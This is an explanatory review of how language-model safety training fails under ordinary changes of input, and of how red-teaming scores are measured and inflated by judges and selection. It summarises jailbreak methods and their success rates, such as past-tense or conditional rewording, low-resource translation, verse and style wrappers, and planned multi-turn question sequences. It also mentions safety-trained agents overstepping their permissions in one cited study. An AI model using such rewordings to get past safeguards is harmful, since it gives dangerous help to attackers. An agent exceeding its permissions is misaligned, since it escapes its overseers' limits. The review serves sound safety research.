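# Can language models identify their own safety gaps under natural distribution shift, and what that means for red-teaming

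## Safety training, safety gaps and red-teaming

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies build chat assistants on these models and train the models to decline requests whose answers would help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a network. This training usually works. When it fails, someone may have worked hard to defeat it, or the request may only have come in a form the training did not prepare the model for. Developers look for these failures by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail, so that they can measure and fix the failures. They could also ask the model itself which harmful requests it would fail to refuse. Judging that idea requires some background, because researchers disagree about what counts as a failure more than is apparent from their published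 percentages.

### Two stages of training

In pre-training, a developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and many styles this way, but it does not reliably learn to refuse harmful requests. Safety training then teaches it to decline or redirect them.

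*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of this second stage at Anthropic. Paid workers talked with a model and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used those choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to give harmful replies low scores. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step to earn higher scores, to push the language model towards replies that the preference model scored as harmless.

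The weak point of safety training is its coverage. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), drawing on an earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues, calls the problem "mismatched generalization", in which a model's general abilities come from extensive data and carry over widely, while its safety training relies on relatively limited data and tends to overfit to it. In the Anthropic study, for example, the models could write programs because they had learned partly from Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code among the 38,961 attacks that the workers wrote. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced some 80% of those attacks.

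A model may extend its safety training to cases that the training did not cover, so thin coverage does not guarantee failure. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that safety-trained agents, which are models that act through software tools, overstepped their permissions for gain less often. This held even after the experimenters changed the names, documents and tool wording, and even after they replaced one overall allowance with a separate limit for each account. By contrast, *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that safe behaviour transferred poorly in drone navigation and customer-management work. Student systems learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks considerably less well. The results may differ because the first experiment changed the wording but kept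 the meaning of the rules, while the second changed the task. Either way, how far safety training generalizes should be measured case by case.

### What a safety gap is

A safety gap is a kind of input on which a model gives harmful help that its safety training should have prevented. Examples are requests in a certain register and requests late in a long conversation. The term refers to a pattern rather than a single failure because models choose their words partly at random. A model that refuses a request 99 times may answer it on the hundredth, and a developer can learn little from one bad answer about what to repair.

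Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, in which the model declines a harmless request. Reducing one mistake tends to increase the other. Ganguli and colleagues remarked that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to be helpful, and the system their workers found hardest to attack seemed to resist largely by being evasive. Over-refusal is clearly harmful in security work, because most people who ask a model for help there are defenders. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the testing company Scale AI, therefore counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. A developer's report of few safety gaps is incomplete without the over-refusal rate.

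Factual errors are different from safety gaps. A model that gets the date of a treaty wrong has misinformed its user, but it had no reason to refuse the question. Even when an error could hurt someone, as a wrong medicine dose could, the remedy is better knowledge, not more refusals. Developers test for the two problems separately. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), has one heading for hallucinations (invented facts) and others for jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get past safeguards).

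Missing capability is the hardest to separate from safety, because a model that is unable to help looks much like one that refuses. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated the requests and had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. The full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also found that attacks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the answers are of little use to the attacker. This is only partly reassuring, because an incompetent answer to a harmful request still shows that the refusal failed, and a more capable successor with the same weakness might give a competent one.

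### How testers score safety

A safety test has a set of harmful requests, a way of putting them to the model, and a judge, which is the person or model that decides whether each answer is harmful. Many tests start from plainly harmful requests that the model normally refuses, called seed requests, and derive variants from them. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test goals for which at least one attempt produced a harmful answer.

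Each of these parts can move the score while the model stays the same. The judge is the easiest to see. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has people grade answers on five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance. Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to a model, once each, and gets these (invented) results:

| Level | What the answer does | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses and explains why | 80 |
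| 2 | Sidesteps or redirects | 8 |
| 3 | Helps in part, with caveats | 6 |
| 4 | Mostly complies, with reservations | 4 |
| 5 | Complies fully | 2 |

For the same model, a judge who counts level 3 and above as harmful reports an attack success rate of 12%, while a stricter judge who requires full compliance reports 2%.

An attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge and the cutoff used. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common automated judges on 1,040 answers that two models gave under one automated attack. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the same scores gave a rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Two judges disagreed about which model was weaker, while hand labels showed little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%).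 The hand labels came from a single annotator, but the disagreement among the automated judges does not depend on them.

Behind the numbers is a question that most studies leave unanswered, namely whether harm means doing what the request asked or producing something that could actually hurt people. The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. Souly and colleagues built their automated judge on the contrary principle:

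score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1, so an answer that complies but is useless scores 0. Compliance seems the better test of whether safety training has failed, while usefulness seems better for estimating danger to the public. But of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

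Automated judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared their verdicts with human labels on the outputs of attacked models and found that the judges did little better than chance. The result is less damning than it sounds, because the people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded easy refusals. Wan and colleagues kept the refusals in and found that all eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040 answers. The errors are concentrated in the 112 answers they disagreed on, which also contain most of the real failures.

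Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed how such errors can create a difference between models out of nothing. If α is the true rate of harmful answers, the rate that a tester should expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

A judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two models can still measure different rates of harmful answers when the true rates are the same. Suppose both models give harmful answers half the time. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second model, the measured rate is 46%. The same arithmetic applies to one model under two phrasings of a request, whenever the phrasing changes the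 style of the answers and the judge's errors depend on style.

An attack success rate also means very little without a stated number of attempts. A request with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try will draw at least one in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because, in one published comparison, the favoured attack got that many attempts per request and its rival got one. They also put unaltered requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its word choice very random, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge. Some of the 83% is surely an artefact, since the set of requests included several that no sensible policy forbids.

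### Red-teaming by people and by models

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces red-teaming from military war-gaming, where a red team had the job of thinking like the enemy, to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins.

The Anthropic study set much of the early pattern for red-teaming language models. Its 324 workers, all in the United States, rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and by that measure about 35% of the attacks worked. Going by the preference model's scores, models trained by reinforcement learning from human choices were harder to attack the larger they were, while the other types showed no such trend. Reviewers who re-read a sample of the conversations agreed only poorly to fairly on which attacks had succeeded. Their Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 at full agreement,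 was 0.32, or 0.49 when they had only to say yes or no. The researchers' own informal attempts also found successful types of attack that were missing from the workers' dataset.

Writing test questions by hand is slow and expensive, so *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write them. The chatbot under test answered the questions, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 such replies, or 3.7%. The rate passed 40% when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies. However, 78% of the questions then contained the same word, because the model had found one weakness and kept exploiting it.

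In that experiment, only 2.3% of the plainly generated questions were offensive, compared with 36% of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset, so the generated questions exposed failures that human adversaries were less likely to find. The 3.7% rate applies to questions generated by a model and does not directly measure how often real users would receive an offensive reply. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure can occur but not how often it does.

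By late 2026 developers treat this work as routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safety work by stage: sandboxed containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after public release. The company's October system card lists single-turn and multi-turn jailbreak tests separately. Outside testers also publish results, including the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models. It uses attacks from public competitions and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every request carried the same 1.4% risk and attempts were independent, about half of the requests would succeed within 50 tries. The risk varies between real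 requests, so the true share is probably lower, but a model with a low single-attempt figure can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

Scale AI's testers ran 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts and found violations 44% of the time in the leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), compared with under 16% for every closed frontier model. These figures come from a vendor, but a different judge would be unlikely to erase such a wide gap. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) usefully reports the rate of unsafe answers to unmodified seed requests beside the rate under attack, so readers can see how much the attack contributed. Its attack success rate differs from the one defined above because it counts single responses rather than goals.

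This work mostly focuses on adversaries. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that the practitioners' way of thinking about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. These vary constantly in ordinary use, even when nobody is attacking the model.

Whether a model could help find the gaps that such variation opens depends on three questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether ordinary changes of input, the kind that arise without any search for failures (natural distribution shift), expose gaps at all. If they rarely do, the model has little to report. The second is whether the model can identify where the gaps are. Recognising that a request is harmful is not enough, since a model might recognise the harm and answer anyway. The third is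 whether the model's reports improve on an outside search. A model could describe its weak spots correctly and still add nothing to what a red team with the same budget would have found.

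## What makes a distribution shift natural

Whether natural distribution shift exposes safety gaps depends on which shifts count as natural. Researchers call a request "natural" when it reads like normal prose, when real users send requests like it, or when nobody selected it for making the model fail. A test can meet only one of these conditions, which makes its percentages easy to misinterpret.

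### Training and deployment distributions

A distribution over inputs gives every possible input a probability. Distribution shift means that the distribution behind a model's training inputs, P, differs from the distribution of the inputs it receives after release, Q. For example, if the training requests were mostly short questions in standard English and users write long messages full of slang, then such messages are common under Q but rare under P.

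The model itself need not change. Let p(x) be the chance that it gives harmful help when it receives input x. Its rate of harmful help under a distribution D is then

rate under D = Σ D(x) × p(x), summed over all inputs x

Releasing a model doesn't change p(x) for any input x. The overall rate changes because the input weights D(x) change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful help on 0.1% of requests in plain English and on 5% of requests in some unusual register. If the unusual register makes up 1% of inputs, the overall rate is about 0.15%. If it makes up 20%, the rate is about 1.1%, roughly seven times as high.

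A chat model has two training distributions, one for pre-training and a much narrower one for safety training. For safety gaps, P is the safety training distribution.

Some failures appear only after release even though the distribution has not shifted. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. A test of a few thousand requests can still miss failures that turn up among billions, because the test was small.

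### From edited images to ordinary text

The contrast between natural and adversarial shift developed in research on image classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called a shift natural if the test used only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone had altered existing images to test robustness, for instance with noise, simulated fog or tiny pixel changes computed to fool a classifier.

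They also separated robustness from plain accuracy. One classifier might fall from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the shifted images, but it has lost far more. So they defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the standard test score

where the expected value comes from a trend line through ordinary classifiers. By this measure, robustness to pixel attacks had almost no correlation with robustness to a freshly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs (−0.05), and robustness to noise and similar corruptions had a weak one (0.24). There was an exception, in that classifiers trained against attacks coped better than expected with small changes between video frames. These are old results about images and prove nothing about chat models. They are a good reason,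 though, not to assume that resistance to red-teaming carries over to ordinary use.

Taori and colleagues count a shift as natural if the images are unedited, which lets in some odd cases. To build the test set ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded photographs and kept the ones that a particular classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Nobody had edited the photographs, so the set counts as a natural shift, although Taori and colleagues do label it "adversarially filtered". Because of the filtering, classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and stronger ones closed the gap quickly. A test set made from one model's failures partly measures how much other models resemble that model. The same caution applies to harmful requests collected because they got past a chatbot's safeguards two years ago.

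Editing is a poor criterion for text. An altered photograph has an original, but any paraphrase is a complete new sentence that somebody might have written first. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) adopted the image researchers' contrast and reserved "natural" for naturally occurring data. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) puts more weight on purpose, since synthetic test sets are meant to challenge a model, not to represent the language people use. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats an attacker's inputs as another shifted distribution, centred on the original one. This fits the formal definition well, because attackers' requests also have a distribution, distinguished by the process that produced it.

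Natural and adversarial shifts can look fairly similar in practice. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) found that models with better ordinary scores also tended to do better on adversarial inputs, but the correlation was weaker than under natural shift.

### Wording, source and purpose

Ordinary wording is the easiest condition to check, because a program can score how plausible a text is. Checking whether an input comes from an ordinary source is harder, because it requires knowing what users send and how often. Whether an input has an ordinary purpose depends on the person who chose it, so no one can determine it from the text alone.

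Definitions based on source and purpose suit the question of everyday safety. A distribution shift is natural when later inputs differ from training inputs through ordinary variation in use, without a search for failures. It is adversarial when someone creates the difference to try to make the model fail. Fluent wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for a natural shift, because users send plenty of garbled text and skilled attackers can write clean prose.

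An "ordinary purpose" can be harmful. Someone who asks a chatbot for help hurting a neighbour, in whatever words come to mind, is not looking for a weakness in the safeguards. If the model helps because the phrasing was unfamiliar, it has failed under natural shift. A well-meaning safety researcher who tries forty phrasings and reports the one that worked has produced an adversarial shift.

### Natural requests near a refused one

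The clearest attempt to test safety training on natural requests comes from Google DeepMind. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) examines whether a model that refuses a harmful request also refuses natural requests close to it in meaning.

They picture text as a set of regions, mostly nested:

- R4 is all text, including gibberish.
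- R3 is the part of R4 that has meaning.
- R2 is text of the kind found in pre-training data, which they use as a stand-in for what users write.
- R1 is the area close to the safety-training data.
- R0 is the safety-training data itself, which need not lie wholly inside R2.

Attacks that add strings of random characters fall in R4, outside R3. Long, contrived scenarios make sense as language and so belong to R3, but the researchers place them far from R2 because people wrote them to defeat a safeguard. The researchers study requests inside R2 and call them "in-distribution", meaning the distribution of pre-training. These requests are still a small shift relative to safety training.

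For a seed request x, they define a neighbourhood of radius ε:

T(x, ε) = { x′ : x′ is a natural prompt and 1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε }

Enc is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows. With ε = 0.3, a variant belongs to the neighbourhood only if it is natural and its cosine with the seed request exceeds 0.7.

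Unlike the distance, which can be computed for any pair of texts, naturalness has no formula, and Addepalli and colleagues tested it indirectly. They had GPT-4o pick the most natural and direct request from lists that mixed their own successful variants with those of four attack methods, and it picked theirs for 96% of 74 seed requests. This test was easy to pass, because several of the rivals contained gibberish and GPT-4o had also worded the variants it preferred. They also used another language model to score the least plausible five-word stretch of each text. Their variants averaged −54.6, near the −48.2 of the seed requests, while the most garbled attack averaged −368. But one attack that relies on contrived scenarios averaged −58.5, so fluency hardly separates it from the supposedly natural variants. Length separates them better, since the variants are about 100 characters long and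 that attack's prompts are about 500.

All of this is evidence about wording. Ordinary wording matters in practice because some defences look for strange text, or change a few words to see whether the attack fails. Three such defences cut the success of the best rival attack on GPT-3.5 from 93% to between 4% and 11%, while the natural variants still succeeded for 82% to 88% of seed requests. However, no user sent these variants, and the study did not compare them with prompts that users do send. It uses resemblance to pre-training text as a proxy for resemblance to those prompts, which is reasonable but untested.

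The study's purpose is mixed. In a talk on the work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) said that, unlike tests of misuse, it aimed at mistakes that affect the larger number of benign users, and described the method as "a random exploration around the seed prompt". The researchers did not use the tested model's replies to improve the variants or give any instruction to defeat safeguards. But they also compared their success rate with those of leading attacks, and they counted success by the best variant out of many.

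Of 100 seed requests, natural variants drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 82% and from GPT-3.5 on 93%. Plain paraphrases did so on 41% and 66%. The versions tested date from January 2024 and November 2023, several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the figures don't describe current products. They also count variants at any distance from the seed, including those outside the neighbourhood that the paper defines. Among variants with a similarity of at least 0.7, the rate on GPT-3.5 was close to 80%, and the researchers published no such figure for GPT-4. In a separate run, GPT-3.5 answered 29 of the 100 seed requests in their original wording, so for those requests there was no refusal to generalize from.

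### Hard cases

Five kinds of input show where the three conditions come apart.

| Input | Ordinary wording | Ordinary source | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase kept because it worked | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Innocent questions assembled towards a harmful end | Yes | Single questions, yes; the sequence, rarely | No |
| A request in the user's own dialect | Yes, for its speakers | Yes | Yes |
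| A harmful request in verse | Yes, as verse | Rarely | Depends on the writer |
| A request in an artificial code | No | Rarely | Usually not |

The paraphrase is the most instructive example because a real user could send exactly the same words. "Natural" and "adversarial" describe how an input was selected, so the same paraphrase is part of natural variation when a user sends it and the textual equivalent of ImageNet-A when a tester picks it from a pile of failures. A tester who wants to make a claim about natural shift should therefore choose the variants before seeing which ones make the model fail, and then report all of them.

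Usage in the field differs most from the definition above in the case of assembled conversations. Ren and colleagues, for instance, call such conversations a natural distribution shift because each question looks harmless by itself. But somebody planned the sequence so that the answers would add up to what the model would have refused to give all at once, which makes it a search for a way around the refusal. A conversation that drifts into dangerous territory because the user got curious would be natural. The two transcripts might look much alike, and a developer reading them afterwards may be unable to tell which one was planned.

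Dialect should be easy to classify as a natural shift. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) lists dialects among the natural shifts in language, along with grammatical errors and differences between speakers. Machine-generated dialect is harder to classify because it may contain forms that no speaker uses. If the tester chose the dialect in advance, the purpose is still ordinary, even though the text doesn't come from an ordinary source.

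People disagree more about whether verse is a natural shift, because poems are normal human writing but very few users put their requests in rhyme. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which tests how robust frontier models are to changes in literary style, defines a jailbreak as a deliberate attempt to obtain unsafe content. By that definition, a tester who rewrites refused requests as poems is jailbreaking, but a user who simply likes writing in verse is not. Most tests with poems rewrite refused requests in this way, so their results belong under adversarial shift.

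Text in an artificial code fails the wording criterion for a natural shift, and nearly always fails the purpose criterion too. One exception to the latter is when programmers paste encoded text from files and error logs into chatbots for their work.

### What a score per seed request measures

Selection among phrasings can inflate a score just as repeated attempts at one wording can. Suppose that each phrasing of a harmful request has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 phrasings does so is

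1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If each phrasing of a request independently has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one phrasing does so is 18% with ten phrasings, and it is almost certain with a thousand. If a tester sends 100 phrasings of each of 100 seed requests, about 200 of the 10,000 messages will draw harmful answers. The failure rate is then 2% per message, but about 87% per seed request if one harmful answer counts as a failure. Both rates are correct, but only the per-message rate resembles the experience of someone who asks once.

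The score per seed request can't be converted into an estimate of how often users meet a failure, because users do not choose evenly among phrasings and the score contains no information about how often they use each one. If phrasing i makes up a share wᵢ of what users send for a request and fails with probability pᵢ, users meet the failure at a rate of Σ wᵢpᵢ. Suppose a request has 100 phrasings, of which exactly two always fail. Users meet the failure 0.2% of the time if each of the two accounts for 0.1% of real messages for that request, and 40% of the time if each accounts for 20%. The score per seed request is a full success for the attacker in both cases.

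Addepalli and colleagues count success per seed request. Each seed had about 1,000 variants, and one successful variant was enough. For the headline figures they did ask each question four times and require a harmful answer at least three times, which screens out flukes but leaves the 1,000 chances in place. To their credit they also published stricter counts, from a separate run in which the models' replies involved as little randomness as possible:

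| Model | Seeds answered as originally worded | Seeds with at least 1 successful variant in 1,000 | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average share of variants that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 68% | 8% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 50% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 68% | 13% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 99% | 89% | 53% | 12.3% |

For GPT-4o, 89% of seed requests had at least one reworded version that succeeded, but only 3.6% of all reworded requests did. This gap is the selection effect in real data. The effect can also change a ranking. Gemma looks slightly weaker than GPT-4o if one success per seed request is enough, but a variant picked at random was only about half as likely to succeed against Gemma. The two percentages are also easy to mix up. In its summary of Addepalli's talk, the research organization FAR.AI wrote that GPT-4o complied with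 over 90% of the reworded requests, which is roughly the share of seed requests with at least one success.

Rewording mattered, and the scores are not just a product of asking many times. When the researchers sent GPT-4o each original request 100 times, with some randomness in the replies, only 3 of the 100 requests drew a harmful answer. The variants got ten times as many attempts, but that does not easily explain the difference between 3 and 89. Repetition alone worked more often on an older model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times, and a model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them.

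The assumption of independence is wrong, and it makes the 87% too high. If every variant had carried the same 3.6% risk for GPT-4o, all 100 seed requests would have failed many times. Instead, 11 never failed and another 21 failed fewer than ten times, so the failures cluster on certain requests. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured the same clustering without any search. They fixed five wordings for each of 370 harmful requests in advance and sent them to five models. If failures were independent, 26% to 58% of the requests, depending on the model, would have produced at least one harmful answer. The observed range was 12% to 28%. Some of this clustering may have occurred because they used the same translation software for three of the wordings.

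Clustering reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it. The share of requests that failed in at least one of Zhou and colleagues' five wordings was still 1.3 to 2.2 times the share that failed in the original wording. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two GPT-4 series models. They refused more than 94% of the time overall, but about a third of the base prompts got past refusal in at least one slightly changed form.

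Nguyen and colleagues point out that judges' mistakes accumulate in the same way. The judge that Addepalli and colleagues used wrongly flagged 10.5% of the safe examples in a set of 300 labelled by people. Its false-alarm rate on GPT-4o's answers must have been much lower, since it flagged only 3.6% of them in total. But even one false alarm per 1,000 harmless answers would give a seed request with 1,000 variants a 63% chance of at least one spurious success. The stricter counts are safer, because at that rate a request would almost never collect ten false alarms, though at 1% it would do so about half the time. The examples printed in the paper are another reason for caution. Several of the successful variants ask how criminals do something or what an offensive message might look like, which a student or a journalist might also ask, and the judge compared the answers with these variants,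 not with the original harmful requests.

None of this makes the score per seed request useless. Jones and colleagues distinguish three quantities that a developer might want: the failure probability of the single worst request, the share of requests whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one of n requests produces a harmful answer. The last of these is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

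and it has the same form as the selection effect. For a harm so grave that one instance is too many, it is the number to worry about, and a developer serving billions of requests should expect rare failures to happen. But the n requests have to be the ones that users send, and the variants in Addepalli and colleagues' study came from a language model.

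## How ordinary changes of input weaken safeguards

Addepalli and colleagues generated rewordings that changed vocabulary, tone and focus at once, so we cannot tell from their results which change mattered. Other researchers have varied one feature of a request, such as its style, grammar or language, while keeping its harmful aim fixed. Most chose the variations in advance, as a test of natural shift requires, but they usually had a program do the rewriting or translating, and many of the models they tested are now old.

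### Style

People often ask a chatbot for an answer in a particular form, such as a list, a news story or code. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tested whether such wording weakens refusals. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven published test sets and had GPT-4o remove the words about style. They then sent both versions to 36 models, the newest from early 2025. Thirty-two of the models gave harmful answers more often to the original version. The increase was largest in the Mistral family, while the Gemma and Llama families showed small increases or even decreases.

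This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of style, because a request without its opening words is often just a noun phrase, which a model can answer with a harmless definition. A smaller experiment added six preset styles to 50 core requests. Its baseline has the same weakness, but all six styles share that baseline, so they can still be compared with one another. On average across the 36 models, the rate of harmful answers rose by 1.5 percentage points for a list, 3.5 for code, 5.1 for a legal document, 10.2 for a poem, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for an answer in Shakespearean English.

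The everyday styles made little difference, except for the news story. Xiao and colleagues describe the poem and Shakespeare styles as stress tests because few real applications use them.

Among the models tested, the effect did not correlate with size or release date. This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and no one seems to have independently repeated the test on them with everyday styles. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* tests frontier models, but with literary rewriting as an attack.

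### Grammatical form

The best-known result on grammar comes from *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the past-tense questions, rising to 88% with 20 differently worded attempts per request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% with 20 attempts. These figures come from a GPT-4 judge. A Llama 3 judge gave much lower 20-attempt rates, 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude, but the effect is still clear.

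Putting the requests in the past tense also turned commands into questions about other people. To see whether the past tense itself mattered, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried the future tense. With 20 attempts per request, it produced harmful answers for 61% of requests on GPT-4o but only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reference to the past therefore accounted for most of the effect on Claude, while much of the effect on GPT-4o may come from something that both rewordings share, such as the question form.

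Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated these possibilities more carefully. They took 100 requests worded as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms, including statements, conditional sentences, and questions in the past, present and future tense. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted a request as a failure if at least one of ten answers was harmful. Every model failed more often with at least one other form than with commands. The increase in failure rate from commands to a model's worst form ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B.

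Picking the worst of the seven forms hardly inflates these figures, because the conditional was the worst for every model and a tester who had chosen it in advance would have measured the same increases. Allowing ten attempts does inflate them. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which the researchers studied in more detail, the increase was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 with a single, non-random answer.

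The past-tense result is one example of a wider weakness, which persists in open models, including some released in 2025. No independent study seems to have re-tested the closed chat models of 2025 and 2026 for it. This is the most important gap in the evidence on grammar, because those are the models most people use.

### Language and dialect

Researchers have re-tested the effect of language more than any other shift, and the safety gap between languages has clearly narrowed for some models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the early findings. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three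 times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, even when the user was not trying to defeat the safeguards.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that newer models gave harmful answers much less often than the 83% that Deng and colleagues had measured for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. They sent 47 requests from the same test set, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, to seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). English was still the safest language for every model. The differences between languages were not statistically significant, but 47 requests are too few to rule out a gap of several points.

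*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers to harmful requests were less harmful in Korean than in English, the reverse of the usual pattern. The requests concerned national security and public safety, native speakers translated them into Korean, and the models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The requests also contained jailbreak tactics such as role-play, many of them written for English. When the researchers removed the tactics and asked directly, closed models' answers were still slightly less harmful in Korean, but open models' answers were more harmful. The direct requests are closer to ordinary use, so the improvement since 2023 may be mostly in closed models. Korean is not a low-resource language, however, so the experiment does not show how these models handle Zulu or Swahili.

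Other results suggest that the gap persists in some cases. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. The model gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 requests in five other languages and to none of 75 in English. The test was small and relied on machine translation and a machine judge. One of its most striking rates, 24% for one group of requests in Yoruba, was based on six answers judged unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker had checked.

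*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and Maab, 2026) introduces a test set for ten African languages and English that takes local culture into account. Models had F1 scores below 60% on appropriate safety behaviour. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, so it is not a rate of harmful answers. A model might handle a translated English request correctly but misjudge a harm that people express in local terms, and the re-tests with translated requests would miss that.

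Published rates of harmful answers by dialect are hard to find. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) concerns bias against African American Language in reward models, which score candidate replies during training. Such a bias could distort what a chat model learns to refuse, but finding it does not show whether the finished model gives harmful answers more often to people who write in that dialect.

### Task

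Safeguards can also weaken when a user asks a model to do a different task with the same harmful material. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that models including Llama 2, Gemini and GPT-4 could summarize harmful documents that they often refused to translate. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) tested 13 models with 1,442 harmful requests. Most of the models were safer when they answered a request directly than when they had to choose the better of two answers or label an answer safe or unsafe. A wrong label can mislead a content moderator, but it doesn't give anyone harmful instructions, so it is not a safety gap by itself.

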